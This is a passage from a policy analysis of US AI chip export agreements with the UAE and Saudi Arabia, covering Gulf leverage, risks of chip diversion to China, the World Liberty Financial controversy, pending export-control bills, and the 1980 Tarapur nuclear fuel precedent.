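The UAE made some of its concessions before the 2025 agreements, when G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings. The UAE has since signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. BIS now calls the country a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, although it made this assessment in a rule that needed such a justification.

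It is unclear how much the UAE has tightened its rules since May 2025. Its main law on exports of sensitive goods dates from 2021, and neither government has published a list of the changes required by the promise to "further align" regulations. David Sacks argued in July 2025 that cheating would be easy to catch because a rack of servers weighs 1,600 kilograms and an inspector can "count the racks" (Combs, *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal*), but counting racks does not show who is renting them over the internet.

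Both states have kept their broader ties with China, and the restrictions apply mainly to the companies and buildings that receive American chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that the UAE could deepen its American technology partnership "while still preserving trade ties with China". Gulf funds put 17 percent of their investments into China in the first half of 2026, making it their second-largest destination. Saudi Arabia gets nearly a quarter of its imports from China and 8.4 percent from the United States, and Huawei runs a cloud region in Riyadh.

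### Defense ties and the war with Iran

In September 2024 the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India had held before. The status provides for closer military cooperation but does not oblige the United States to defend the UAE. Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with Washington on 18 November 2025, the day the White House announced the AI memorandum. According to the White House, the agreement makes it easier for American arms companies to work in the kingdom and includes Saudi money towards the cost of American forces. It is not a mutual-defense treaty. Saudi Arabia had also asked to buy 48 F-35 fighter jets, according to Callen.

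The war with Iran then made relations with the UAE much more important to Washington. In *Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community*, Al Otaiba (2026) told American companies that by mid-March 2026 Iran had launched nearly 2,000 missiles and drones at the UAE, more than at any other country. Between March and May, the US government approved arms sales to the UAE worth about $8.6 billion, more than half of it for the THAAD missile-defense system.

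Emirati officials used the Iran war to ask for chips. Sheikh Tahnoon and others had lobbied for years, and they approached the White House after the American operation, Epic Fury, began. According to a Wall Street Journal account in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, they pointed to India, which had received better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner. BIS wrote in its July rule that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the operation, but did not describe that role. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connected the rule change to the UAE's growing part in American strategy toward Iran.

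The AI agreement predates the war, so the war cannot be the original reason for supplying the chips, but it probably explains why they became licence-free as early as the summer of 2026. Emirati officials could therefore resent losing the July rule far more than losing the May 2025 framework. They could describe the framework as a business deal that a new president might revise, but see the rule as a reward for help under fire.

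The connection with defense could also make a withdrawal easier to manage, because a US government that wanted to stop supplying chips could offer the UAE something else it needs, such as interceptors or aircraft. This could work with G42 because it belongs to a state with other priorities, but it would not work with a company whose whole business is computing.

### Holding back money

The Gulf states could respond most easily by slowing investment. Neither investment pledge has published annual targets, so a fund could let a deal lapse without announcing a change in policy. Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, treats the Gulf's large funds as a way to invest in national power as well as in companies. Some American firms would notice a slowdown quickly. Patterson, in *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, warns that several of the largest technology companies and investment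 managers are vulnerable if the funds shift toward domestic needs.

In 2016 Saudi officials warned that the kingdom might sell as much as $750 billion of American assets if Congress allowed the families of September 11 victims to sue it. Congress passed the law over President Obama's veto, and the kingdom did not follow through. It did freeze new trade and investment with Canada in 2018 after Canadian diplomats criticized its arrests of activists, but Canada mattered much less to it than the United States. A mass sale would lower the price of the kingdom's remaining American assets, and according to Callen, it holds only 1.1 percent of all foreign-held American securities.

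Two things would weaken the threat further. First, Saudi Arabia is already short of money. AGSI says the kingdom has to choose between its domestic projects and its American commitments while oil prices are low, and AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* (2026) finds that PIF now puts investment returns ahead of growth in its assets. Washington would lose little if the kingdom withheld money it was unlikely to spend. Second, a government that capped the training of large models would also reduce the need for new data centers, so losing the financing for them would matter less to it and might even help it. The loss would still matter to the companies that wanted the money.

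### Turning to Chinese chips and models

The Trump administration has argued for selling chips to the Gulf states on the grounds that they could buy Chinese ones instead. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," Sacks said in July 2025. Something similar happened with armed drones. In the 2010s the United States refused to sell them to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and both bought Chinese ones. Washington loosened its drone export policy in 2020, partly to compete with China.

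AI chips are much harder to replace, mostly because China does not have enough of them. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did about a third as much arithmetic per second as a GB300. All 200,000 would therefore have equalled about 65,000 GB300s, too few to fill the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, equal to about 190,000 GB300s. At that rate, filling 1 GW of the campus would take its entire output for two and a half years.

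Huawei may have exceeded that plan, and it has newer chips on the way. But Chinese AI companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, so they would compete with Gulf buyers for every chip Huawei makes. In 2025 Huawei reportedly offered Gulf customers a few thousand chips of an older model, and no large purchase followed. Its systems also needed more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same work, so a Gulf data center with a fixed power supply would get less than half the compute from them.

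The UAE would also face legal and commercial obstacles to using Chinese chips. In May 2025, on the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. An Emirati company that installed them would risk losing parts and support for the Nvidia chips it already had. OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle would not move into a data center full of Huawei equipment. The UAE could perhaps run some government computing on Chinese chips, but not the campus it has planned.

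Anyone can download the leading Chinese models for free and run them on American chips. Researchers in Abu Dhabi, working with G42, already built K2 Think on an Alibaba model in 2025, and Saudi Aramco has used DeepSeek's models. If Washington restricted access to the best American models, Gulf users could switch to somewhat weaker Chinese ones within weeks.

The UAE could also retaliate with the chips it already has. It could stop sharing data on how G42 uses its clusters and let Chinese companies rent more time on them. This would undo what Washington bargained for, but it would also confirm what critics of the agreements have said about G42, and BIS could respond by sanctioning the company. The UAE would probably try this only after giving up hope of getting more chips.

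### Limiting military cooperation

American aircraft operate from Al Dhafra air base in the UAE and Prince Sultan air base in Saudi Arabia, and each government decides what they may do from there. Both have used that power recently. According to the Washington Institute, Al Otaiba said his government had told Iran that "UAE territory and airspace wouldn't be used for strikes" if war broke out. His statement is hard to reconcile with the support that BIS praised in July. The UAE may have changed its policy after Iran attacked it, or helped in other ways, such as air defense. EnterpriseAM cites unconfirmed reports that Saudi Arabia did not agree to let American forces use King Fahd air base until after the war had begun.

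In these cases the two governments were trying to stay out of a war, not to punish Washington over trade. New Lines Magazine's *Saudi Arabia Bets Everything on Restraint* describes the good reason Saudi Arabia has to keep its distance from the fighting. Closing a base over chips, by contrast, would remove some of its protection for the sake of a data center. The UAE would be taking the same risk while relying mainly on American-made interceptors for its defense. A smaller step, such as slower approval for flights or less shared intelligence, would be less risky for the UAE and could still hamper American commanders in a crisis.

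### Oil

Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi both joined the 1973 oil embargo against the United States. A closer parallel is October 2022, when OPEC+, the oil producers' group led by Saudi Arabia and Russia, cut its production target by two million barrels a day just before the American midterm elections, even though the Biden administration had asked for a delay. Biden promised consequences for Saudi Arabia but imposed hardly any. The Saudis said they had acted for economic reasons, and a government angry about chips could cut production and give the same explanation.

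Threatening to withhold oil is a weaker form of pressure now, particularly for the UAE. It decided in 2026 to leave OPEC so that it could produce more, and Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* (2026) notes that it can invest the extra revenue abroad, including in the United States. To put pressure on Washington, it would have to give up that revenue without partners to share the loss. Saudi Arabia still has partners, but the war has made its exports precarious. About three-quarters of its crude now leaves through Yanbu on the Red Sea, where a missile attack targeted the refinery in July. Saudi Arabia is short of money and struggling to keep its exports moving, so it would be unlikely to cut them over chips.

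### Who needs whom more?

On most measures the Gulf states need Washington more than it needs them. Saudi Arabia bought 0.8 percent of American exports in 2024 and supplied 0.4 percent of American imports. The UAE bought more, $31.4 billion of American goods in 2025, but that was still under 2 percent of the total. Both countries peg their currencies to the dollar, and neither has another protector. The Fiker Institute (2026), a research group in Dubai, concedes that the Gulf states lack viable alternatives to American protection, though it argues that the war exposed serious gaps in it.

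The same war has given the Gulf states reasons to look for other partners. The American Security Project, a Washington research group, points to a recent defense pact between Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan and expects more such arrangements, though not a break with the United States. Callen's *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship* finds that the war has also halted the growth of economic ties between the Gulf states and the United States, probably for a limited time.

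The imbalance makes it unlikely that either state could force a determined US government to keep the chips coming, but a cutoff would still hurt the United States. Trade shares understate what the UAE can offer in a war with Iran, when a base or an intelligence report matters more than a year of exports. Slowing chip deliveries during such a war would therefore do the United States much more harm than slowing them in peacetime. In peacetime, past behavior suggests that the UAE would protest in private, ask for compensation in arms or trade, and sign fewer American deals. Most of the lost business would fall on Boeing, Nvidia and the AI companies that count on Gulf money, all of which can lobby Washington more effectively than Abu Dhabi can.

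## Who in Washington supports the agreements, and who could undo them?

The agreements' main defenders are in the Trump administration, and their loudest opponents are Democrats in Congress. Many Republicans want tighter limits on chip sales to China, but few seem to have attacked the Gulf agreements since Trump made them. A president can withdraw the export permissions without Congress, but Congress needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end them by law. Until January 2029, Congress is therefore more likely to investigate the agreements and add conditions than to end them. A new president could stop the exports that month, but by then the Abu Dhabi campus may hold several hundred thousand chips.

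### The case for supplying the Gulf

Officials such as David Sacks defend the agreements mainly as a way to keep Huawei out of the region, but Huawei makes so few AI chips that this is less of a danger than they suggest.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, made a broader argument in a January 2026 memo on what he calls "compute diplomacy". He sees the United States and China in a "compute marathon", in which the country with the most computing power leads. To stay ahead, he argues, the United States has to build computing capacity both at home and with partners abroad, mainly in the Gulf. American cloud companies could serve Asia and Africa from there, and the Gulf states would stay tied to American technology as they grew. Soliman thought the 35,000 chips that each Gulf company had just received permission to buy were a modest number, but he valued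 the decision because it created a legal route for far larger exports.

War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) presents the deals as a tool of American power. By attaching safeguards to chips and cloud access, Washington can crowd out Chinese platforms, bring its partners' security policies closer to its own and set rules for how they use AI. This works only if the United States might withhold the chips, because a customer who is sure of supply has little reason to keep accepting audits. Supporters therefore can't easily argue that Washington must never cut the Gulf off, but they can argue that it should do so only in response to misconduct. A general slowdown would hit buyers who had met every condition and give them less reason to keep complying.

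The agreements also bring in Gulf capital. For example, the UAE has promised to match its own data centers with ones in the United States. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a possible "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology to diversify its economies. This part of the case for the agreements depends on the United States wanting as much compute as it can get. A government that had decided to slow AI down would no longer want that, but it would still have to answer the argument about China, especially if Chinese companies were not slowing down too.

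### Would the decision be hard to reverse?

Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to the UAE agreement in the Washington Post in 2025. Combs reports that they considered putting the data centers in a second conflict-prone region a serious and avoidable mistake, and warned that the decision would "prove difficult to reverse". The first region is presumably Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

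Just before Trump's Gulf tour, Winter-Levy and a Carnegie colleague had made a related argument in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). They compared the planned sales to Russia's sale of Alaska in 1867 for $7.2 million, decades before geologists struck oil there. They also warned that the United States, which had stopped depending on the Middle East for oil, should not start depending on it for AI. They saw less risk in smaller sales, especially to data centers that American companies operate.

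The comparison to Russia's sale of Alaska fits the hardware better than the export permissions. Russia gave up all control over the territory, whereas Washington can still stop further shipments. But it can't bring back chips already delivered or move the power plants and buildings. A reversal also becomes harder as American tenants move in, because a cutoff would disrupt their services as well as G42's. Chivvis and Winter-Levy were therefore right that delay makes a reversal harder, though the obstacles are more commercial and physical than legal.

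These critics do not want less AI overall. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have little time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. They might support moving Gulf capacity to democratic countries but oppose a slowdown.

### Diversion to China

Critics worry that chips sold to the Gulf will end up in China, or that Chinese companies will use them over the internet. Sacks replied in 2025 that stories of smuggling were "blown wildly out of proportion" and that the Gulf states would honor their security agreements.

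Later evidence counts against his view of smuggling in general. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. These cases don't show that G42 or Humain took part in smuggling.

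According to a 2022 American intelligence assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times revealed the assessment in October 2025, and *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) summarizes it. G42 rejected the accusation as false and defamatory. The Biden administration had considered putting the company on the Entity List.

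G42's defenders can answer that all this happened before it removed its Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese investments. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report from Senate Banking Democrats, casts doubt on how complete that break was. It cites reporting that G42 moved its Chinese investments to a new investment firm, which would mean the investments stayed in Abu Dhabi.

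Remote use is harder to rule out than smuggling because no hardware has to leave the building. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI computing, to run its tracking software if they are outside the United States. The US government could then audit where the processors are. G42's cloud business and Humain may both count as neoclouds, but a processor's location doesn't show who is renting it. G42's history is a reason for caution, though it doesn't establish that anyone has diverted chips licensed since 2025. Outsiders can't determine whether anyone has while the licence conditions and monitoring data remain secret.

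### War and authoritarian rule

The warning about a conflict-prone region proved correct within a year, when drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain at the start of the war with Iran. *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, including sites linked to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The strikes interrupted banking, transport and food-delivery apps, and the damaged Emirati site was still down two and a half months later, according to EnterpriseAM.

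Supporters can point out that construction has continued. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, says the incentives for building in the Gulf "remain for now". Cheap power and state money keep the projects attractive to their owners. But the attacks give a later American government a reason to put new capacity elsewhere without accusing either Gulf state of wrongdoing.

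Supporters have a weaker answer to the charge that the chips will strengthen authoritarian governments. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee note that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, used to run a messaging company whose app American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. The Emirati government reportedly used the app to follow users' movements and conversations. Supporters reply that American companies will run much of the new compute and that Gulf governments could otherwise buy surveillance technology from China. That reply doesn't cover chips that the Emirati state runs itself. Since July 2026, its agencies, including the armed forces, have been able to receive any number of chips without a licence. The safeguards that G42 and American officials have described in public are mainly meant to keep China out, and barely address what the UAE may do to its own residents.

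### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors tied to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Trump and his sons founded the company in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. The buyer, Aryam Investment 1, reportedly paid or promised $500 million. The Wall Street Journal made the deal public a year later.

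House Oversight Democrats (2026) set out the reported payments in a letter to the Commerce Department's acting inspector general. About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Witkoff. G42's chief executive and general counsel received two of World Liberty's five board seats. In May 2025 MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The UAE agreement on AI followed within weeks.

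World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said that any claim linking the company's stake sale to the chip decisions was "100% false" and that Trump and Witkoff had no role in the sale, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). The White House said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflicts of interest. White House counsel David Warrington said that Witkoff stays out of official matters that could affect his finances. A person close to Witkoff, however, told the newspaper that Witkoff was briefed on the G42 negotiations but took no part in them. Trump has said he did not know of the stake sale when the parties signed it, The Defiant reports.

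The timing and the overlapping people justify an investigation, but they don't prove that anyone traded chips for money. The Biden administration was already negotiating with Sheikh Tahnoon about AI in 2024. Senate Banking Democrats list the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule as one of ten favors to the UAE, but the repeal helped every country subject to the rule's caps. Humain, which has no known stake in World Liberty, received permission for 35,000 chips on the same day and announced terms as G42. In their letter, the Democrats also overstate what G42 gained, because they count the 500,000 chips a year in a reported draft as an approved export. The July 2026 rule looks less even-handed, because it gave G42 what no Saudi company got. But by then the UAE had supported the United States in a war, which gave the administration a separate reason to reward it.

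So far the inquiries have mostly been requests from Democrats. The February letter asked the inspector general to find out who had approved the licences and whether career officials had objected. Two days later, senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the Treasury whether the government's committee on foreign investment had reviewed the stake, according to Catenaa's *Warren, Kim demand CFIUS probe of UAE crypto deal* (2026). In July Warren called the new export rule a "corrupt deal" and demanded that the commerce secretary and the head of BIS testify, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). None of these efforts seems to have produced a public finding. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the company and the White House repeated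 their denials when a Democratic lawmaker raised the timing again in November.

The Constitution forbids officeholders to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, and House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) argues that Trump's crypto businesses violate this rule. For World Liberty, the answer could depend largely on when the payments were made and whether they really came from a foreign state. Trump was not yet in office when the parties signed the deal, but $250 million was only the first instalment. The buyer was a private company backed by a senior official.

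### Would a later government feel less bound?

A later US administration that believed Trump had sold the permissions would probably feel little duty to keep them. It could describe the agreements as the Trump family's private deal rather than a national commitment. Treaty law lets a state treat its consent as invalid if the other side obtained it by corrupting the state's representative. Governments have hardly ever used that rule, and Washington wouldn't need it to leave agreements that don't appear to be binding.

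The allegation would do much less to justify a slowdown. It concerns G42, MGX and their chairman, and gives no reason to stop supplying Microsoft in Abu Dhabi or Humain in Riyadh. It also wouldn't cancel out what the UAE did afterwards, such as its help against Iran. Silence from Emirati officials isn't a denial, but they would certainly take a public charge of bribery as an insult, and might resent it more than losing the chips. A government that wanted both to punish G42 and to slow AI would do better to handle the two separately, by restricting G42 over the World Liberty deal, with evidence, and applying the slowdown to every company under one rule.

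### What Congress can do

Congress can rewrite export controls by statute, for example to require a licence for every advanced chip sent to the Gulf or to ban the exports. The president could veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Congress can also cancel a recent agency rule by passing a joint resolution, which follows a simplified procedure in the Senate. The president can veto that too. The July 2026 rule may also be too old to cancel this way by the time the new Congress meets.

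Some members want Congress to review chip exports as it reviews arms sales. The administration would notify Congress of a planned export, and members would have a fixed period to pass a resolution against it. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. When it voted in 2019 to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. But members would at least learn what the government is about to approve. They would not be notified of exports to recipients that no longer need a licence, unless Congress changed that exemption as well.

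Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Huang testified in both chambers during the first week of December, and a headline beside Faisal's article reports a Senate vote to subpoena Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he skips a hearing on 17 December about Nvidia chips in China. Congress could also make officials explain the G42 licences under oath.

Congress could also use a spending bill to bar BIS from spending money on extending G42's approval. The approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, so this would end it without a ban on exports. Barring BIS from spending money on processing licences would have little effect on the listed Emirati recipients, who don't need them. Trump could veto the spending bill, but he might have to shut down part of the government to do so.

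### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing its first major restrictions on AI chip sales since the Gulf agreements. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He backed the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) and Faisal.

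| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 | Likely effect on the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Due to join the defense bill | Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking, inventory checks or similar security for exported chips | Due to join the defense bill | Covers chips sent to the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
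| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | Due to join the defense bill | Leaves Huawei with fewer chips to offer Gulf buyers |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern | Passed the Senate in October 2025, then dropped from that year's defense bill | Could delay Gulf orders if either state counted as a country of concern |

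Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that he was responding to Trump's plan to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Lawfare. Lawfare describes the bill's targets as adversary nations, so its sales ban probably doesn't cover the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The clause on remote access matters more to them, because it would close much of the gap that the July rule seems to have left for Chinese customers of Emirati data centers.

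Part of the bill could help the Gulf. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Republican members the bill would speed up exports to allies. If the final text requires faster approval and counts the UAE as an ally, a later president who wanted to slow the supply would have to overcome a statute as well as an export rule. The statute would be a stronger obstacle than anything in the published agreements.

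The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf more directly, because the version that the House committee passed in March 2026 covers chips exported to any foreign country, according to the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026). The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a way of checking whether someone has diverted the chips, and could choose between methods such as location checks by signal and periodic audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that periodic inspections give a smuggler time to hide the evidence and that the deadlines are too long. Her first objection is a good one, since a Gulf operator that knew the inspection date could prepare for it. Even so, a later government planning a slowdown would benefit from having a legal duty to verify where chips are instead of G42's voluntary reporting.

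The GAIN AI Act was popular, but negotiators removed it from the 2025 defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Warren describes the UAE as one of the countries of concern that the act would have covered, but its effect on Emirati orders would have depended on how the final text defined "country of concern."

Nvidia is in a weaker position this year. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill, because he wants its money for the military and the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least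 a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent. He said this around the time of Scott's endorsement, so the estimate may now be too low.

### What the midterm elections change

The outgoing Congress is handling the defense bill. Democrats gained seats in the November 2026 elections, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Until then, as The Defiant pointed out, Republicans decide whether Congress holds the hearings on World Liberty that Democrats have demanded.

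A party with a majority in either chamber chooses that chamber's committee chairs, who can schedule hearings and usually issue subpoenas. Democrats have already sent letters asking for the texts of any agreements with the UAE on diversion, the risk assessments behind the licences and the names of the officials who approved them. With a majority, they could demand the same documents from Lutnick and World Liberty, and go to court if either refused. The first months of 2027 would be a useful time to investigate, because BIS has to decide by April whether to extend G42's approval, and officials may hesitate to extend it during an investigation.

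The elections do not give Democrats enough votes to override a veto, so they would need many Republicans to join them. The two parties agree far more about China than about the UAE, and all fifteen members who signed the February letter were Democrats. But Republicans have distrusted G42 before. In July 2024, some wrote to the Biden administration about G42's ties to China when Microsoft invested in the company. A senator also recalled in the Congressional Record (2026) that members of both parties had opposed selling AI chips to the UAE. Republican doubts may return if investigators find diverted chips in the Gulf, or once Trump is no longer in office to defend the agreements.

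### What a new president could do in 2029

The president who takes office on 20 January 2029 could withdraw the permissions for both countries, and restrict chip exports elsewhere, without a vote in Congress and without having to show that the agreements were corrupt. A Republican might prefer to keep the agreements, and a Democrat might keep the supply to American companies while cutting off G42.

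Critics wanted to stop Stargate UAE in 2025, but its full gigawatt may be finished by the time a new president takes office in 2029, with room for about 500,000 chips. American companies would then be running services on many of those chips, and stopping shipments would mainly affect replacements and the next four gigawatts. A president who wanted to limit how the first gigawatt was used would need the cooperation of its American operators and of Abu Dhabi.

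## What did it cost the United States to go back on earlier supply promises?

In the three cases that most resemble a cutoff of chips, the United States annoyed a partner, lost some business and kept the relationship. India stopped getting American fuel for its Tarapur nuclear plant after 1980, Saudi Arabia waited three and a half years for bombs, and the UAE never received the F-35 fighter jets. All three found other suppliers for at least part of what they wanted. Fear of breaking a promise can also keep Washington from cutting off supplies. President Carter shipped India fuel that his own regulator had refused to license, partly so that India could not accuse the United States of breaking its word.

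### What makes a promise expensive to break

No court can enforce most promises between governments, so partners look for other reasons to believe them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. He can "tie hands" by making the commitment in a way that leads audiences at home to punish him if he drops it. Fearon calls these penalties audience costs. Or he can "sink costs" by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilizing troops. A government that did not care would not spend that money.

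When a promise falls due, the political penalty for breaking it (audience costs) can tie a president's hands, but money already spent cannot. Suppose keeping the promise would bring the president a loss of *c*, breaking it would bring audience costs of *a*, and the government has already spent *s*. The total loss is *s + c* if the president keeps the promise and *s + a* if he breaks it, so he keeps it only if *c* is smaller than *a*. The earlier spending shows how much the government cared at the time.

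The Gulf states have borne most of the sunk costs of the chip agreements, in buildings and power supply. This spending shows how firmly they expect the chips, but it does not constrain an American president. Official statements that the agreements are "ironclad" constrain him slightly. But few American voters would punish a president for sending fewer chips to Abu Dhabi, and in survey experiments Americans have been more forgiving of a leader who backs down if he cites new information. New evidence that AI is dangerous would count as such information. Domestically, a president would have more reason to worry about the companies that sell the chips or rent the buildings.

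### Does one broken promise damage the others?

A president might also fear that other countries would stop trusting the United States. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer doubted in 1996 that reputations work this way. He argued that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute this to the circumstances and do not conclude that it will back down again. In case studies of the 1930s and the Cold War, Daryl Press similarly found in 2005 that Nazi leaders and American officials predicted an opponent's behavior from its power and what it had at stake, not from its past retreats.

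Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that leaders judge what an opponent has at stake partly from its past behavior. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already drawn their conclusions from that behavior and no longer mention it. For example, before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over a colony. A historian who read only the records of the crisis itself would miss this reasoning.

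They therefore tested whether countries that back down face more challenges later. Their data covered 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. They gave a country a bad reputation score if it gave in without using force, then reduced the score by a tenth each year until it reached zero. They controlled for military capability, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the country had been in.

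A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded for ten years. The increase was about 60 percent when the country it had yielded to was left out, so bystanders also responded to the yielding, but less strongly. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A change of leader made no clear difference.

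These results are about resolve, a state's willingness to risk war. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say the results leave open whether reputations for reliability are equally general. The distinction matters here because a president who stopped chip exports over the objections of Nvidia and two Gulf governments would look unreliable as a supplier, but hardly timid. The closest evidence on reliability comes from alliances. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in a War on the Rocks article for general readers, cite research finding that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms.

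The disagreement has since narrowed. A critic who answered them in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences others, but denied that the United States has to intervene in one country to be believed in another. A later review of the field, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describes a growing consensus that reputation matters under certain conditions. If reliability works roughly as resolve does, a chip cutoff would worry other buyers of American chips far more than, say, a treaty ally that relies on American troops. A president elected in 2028 could not count on the Gulf states to treat the promise as his predecessor's alone.

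### Tarapur: the promise and the law that overrode it

The Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, has two American-built reactors. In an agreement signed in August 1963, the United States promised to sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for the plant for thirty years, up to a fixed total (United Nations, 1964). In return, India promised to run the plant on no other fuel and use it only for peaceful purposes.

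Nobody disputed that the fuel agreement with India was binding. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1963) held a hearing on it, and it took effect once both governments had confirmed that they had met their constitutional requirements. It explicitly subjected exports of other equipment, but not fuel, to American licensing rules. The United States could end the agreement if India broke the safeguards or if the two governments failed to agree on terms for international inspection. In the second case, it first had to give India enough warning to find another source of power. The agreement did not let the United States stop supplying fuel because its policy had changed. The published UAE text has no comparable terms.

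In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in what it called a peaceful test. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period of up to two years, a country without recognized nuclear weapons could receive American reactor fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India allowed inspection at Tarapur but refused it at plants it had built itself unless the nuclear powers accepted the same rule.

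Congress had therefore added a condition, for safety reasons, to a promise the United States had already made. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told senators in 1980 that, as far as the administration knew, India had met all its obligations under the 1963 agreement.

### The fight over the 1980 shipments

The 1978 law left licensing to an independent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but let the president overrule it, subject to a vote in Congress. Carter did so within weeks, sending India 7.6 tonnes of fuel after the commissioners split two to two in April 1978. In the White House message *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, he called the fuel "an existing commitment" and argued that refusing would make India less likely to accept wider inspections.

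Two years later India had still not accepted them. In May 1980 the commission voted five to none against two further shipments, according to LCV's *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980), an environmental group's record of the later Senate vote. The State Department argued that both applications fell within the grace period, because the exporter had filed them in time and planned to ship before the deadline. On 19 June Carter approved 39.7 tonnes. One of his reasons, he wrote in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), was to avoid an Indian claim that the United States had broken the agreement, which would free India from its promise not to extract plutonium from the used fuel.

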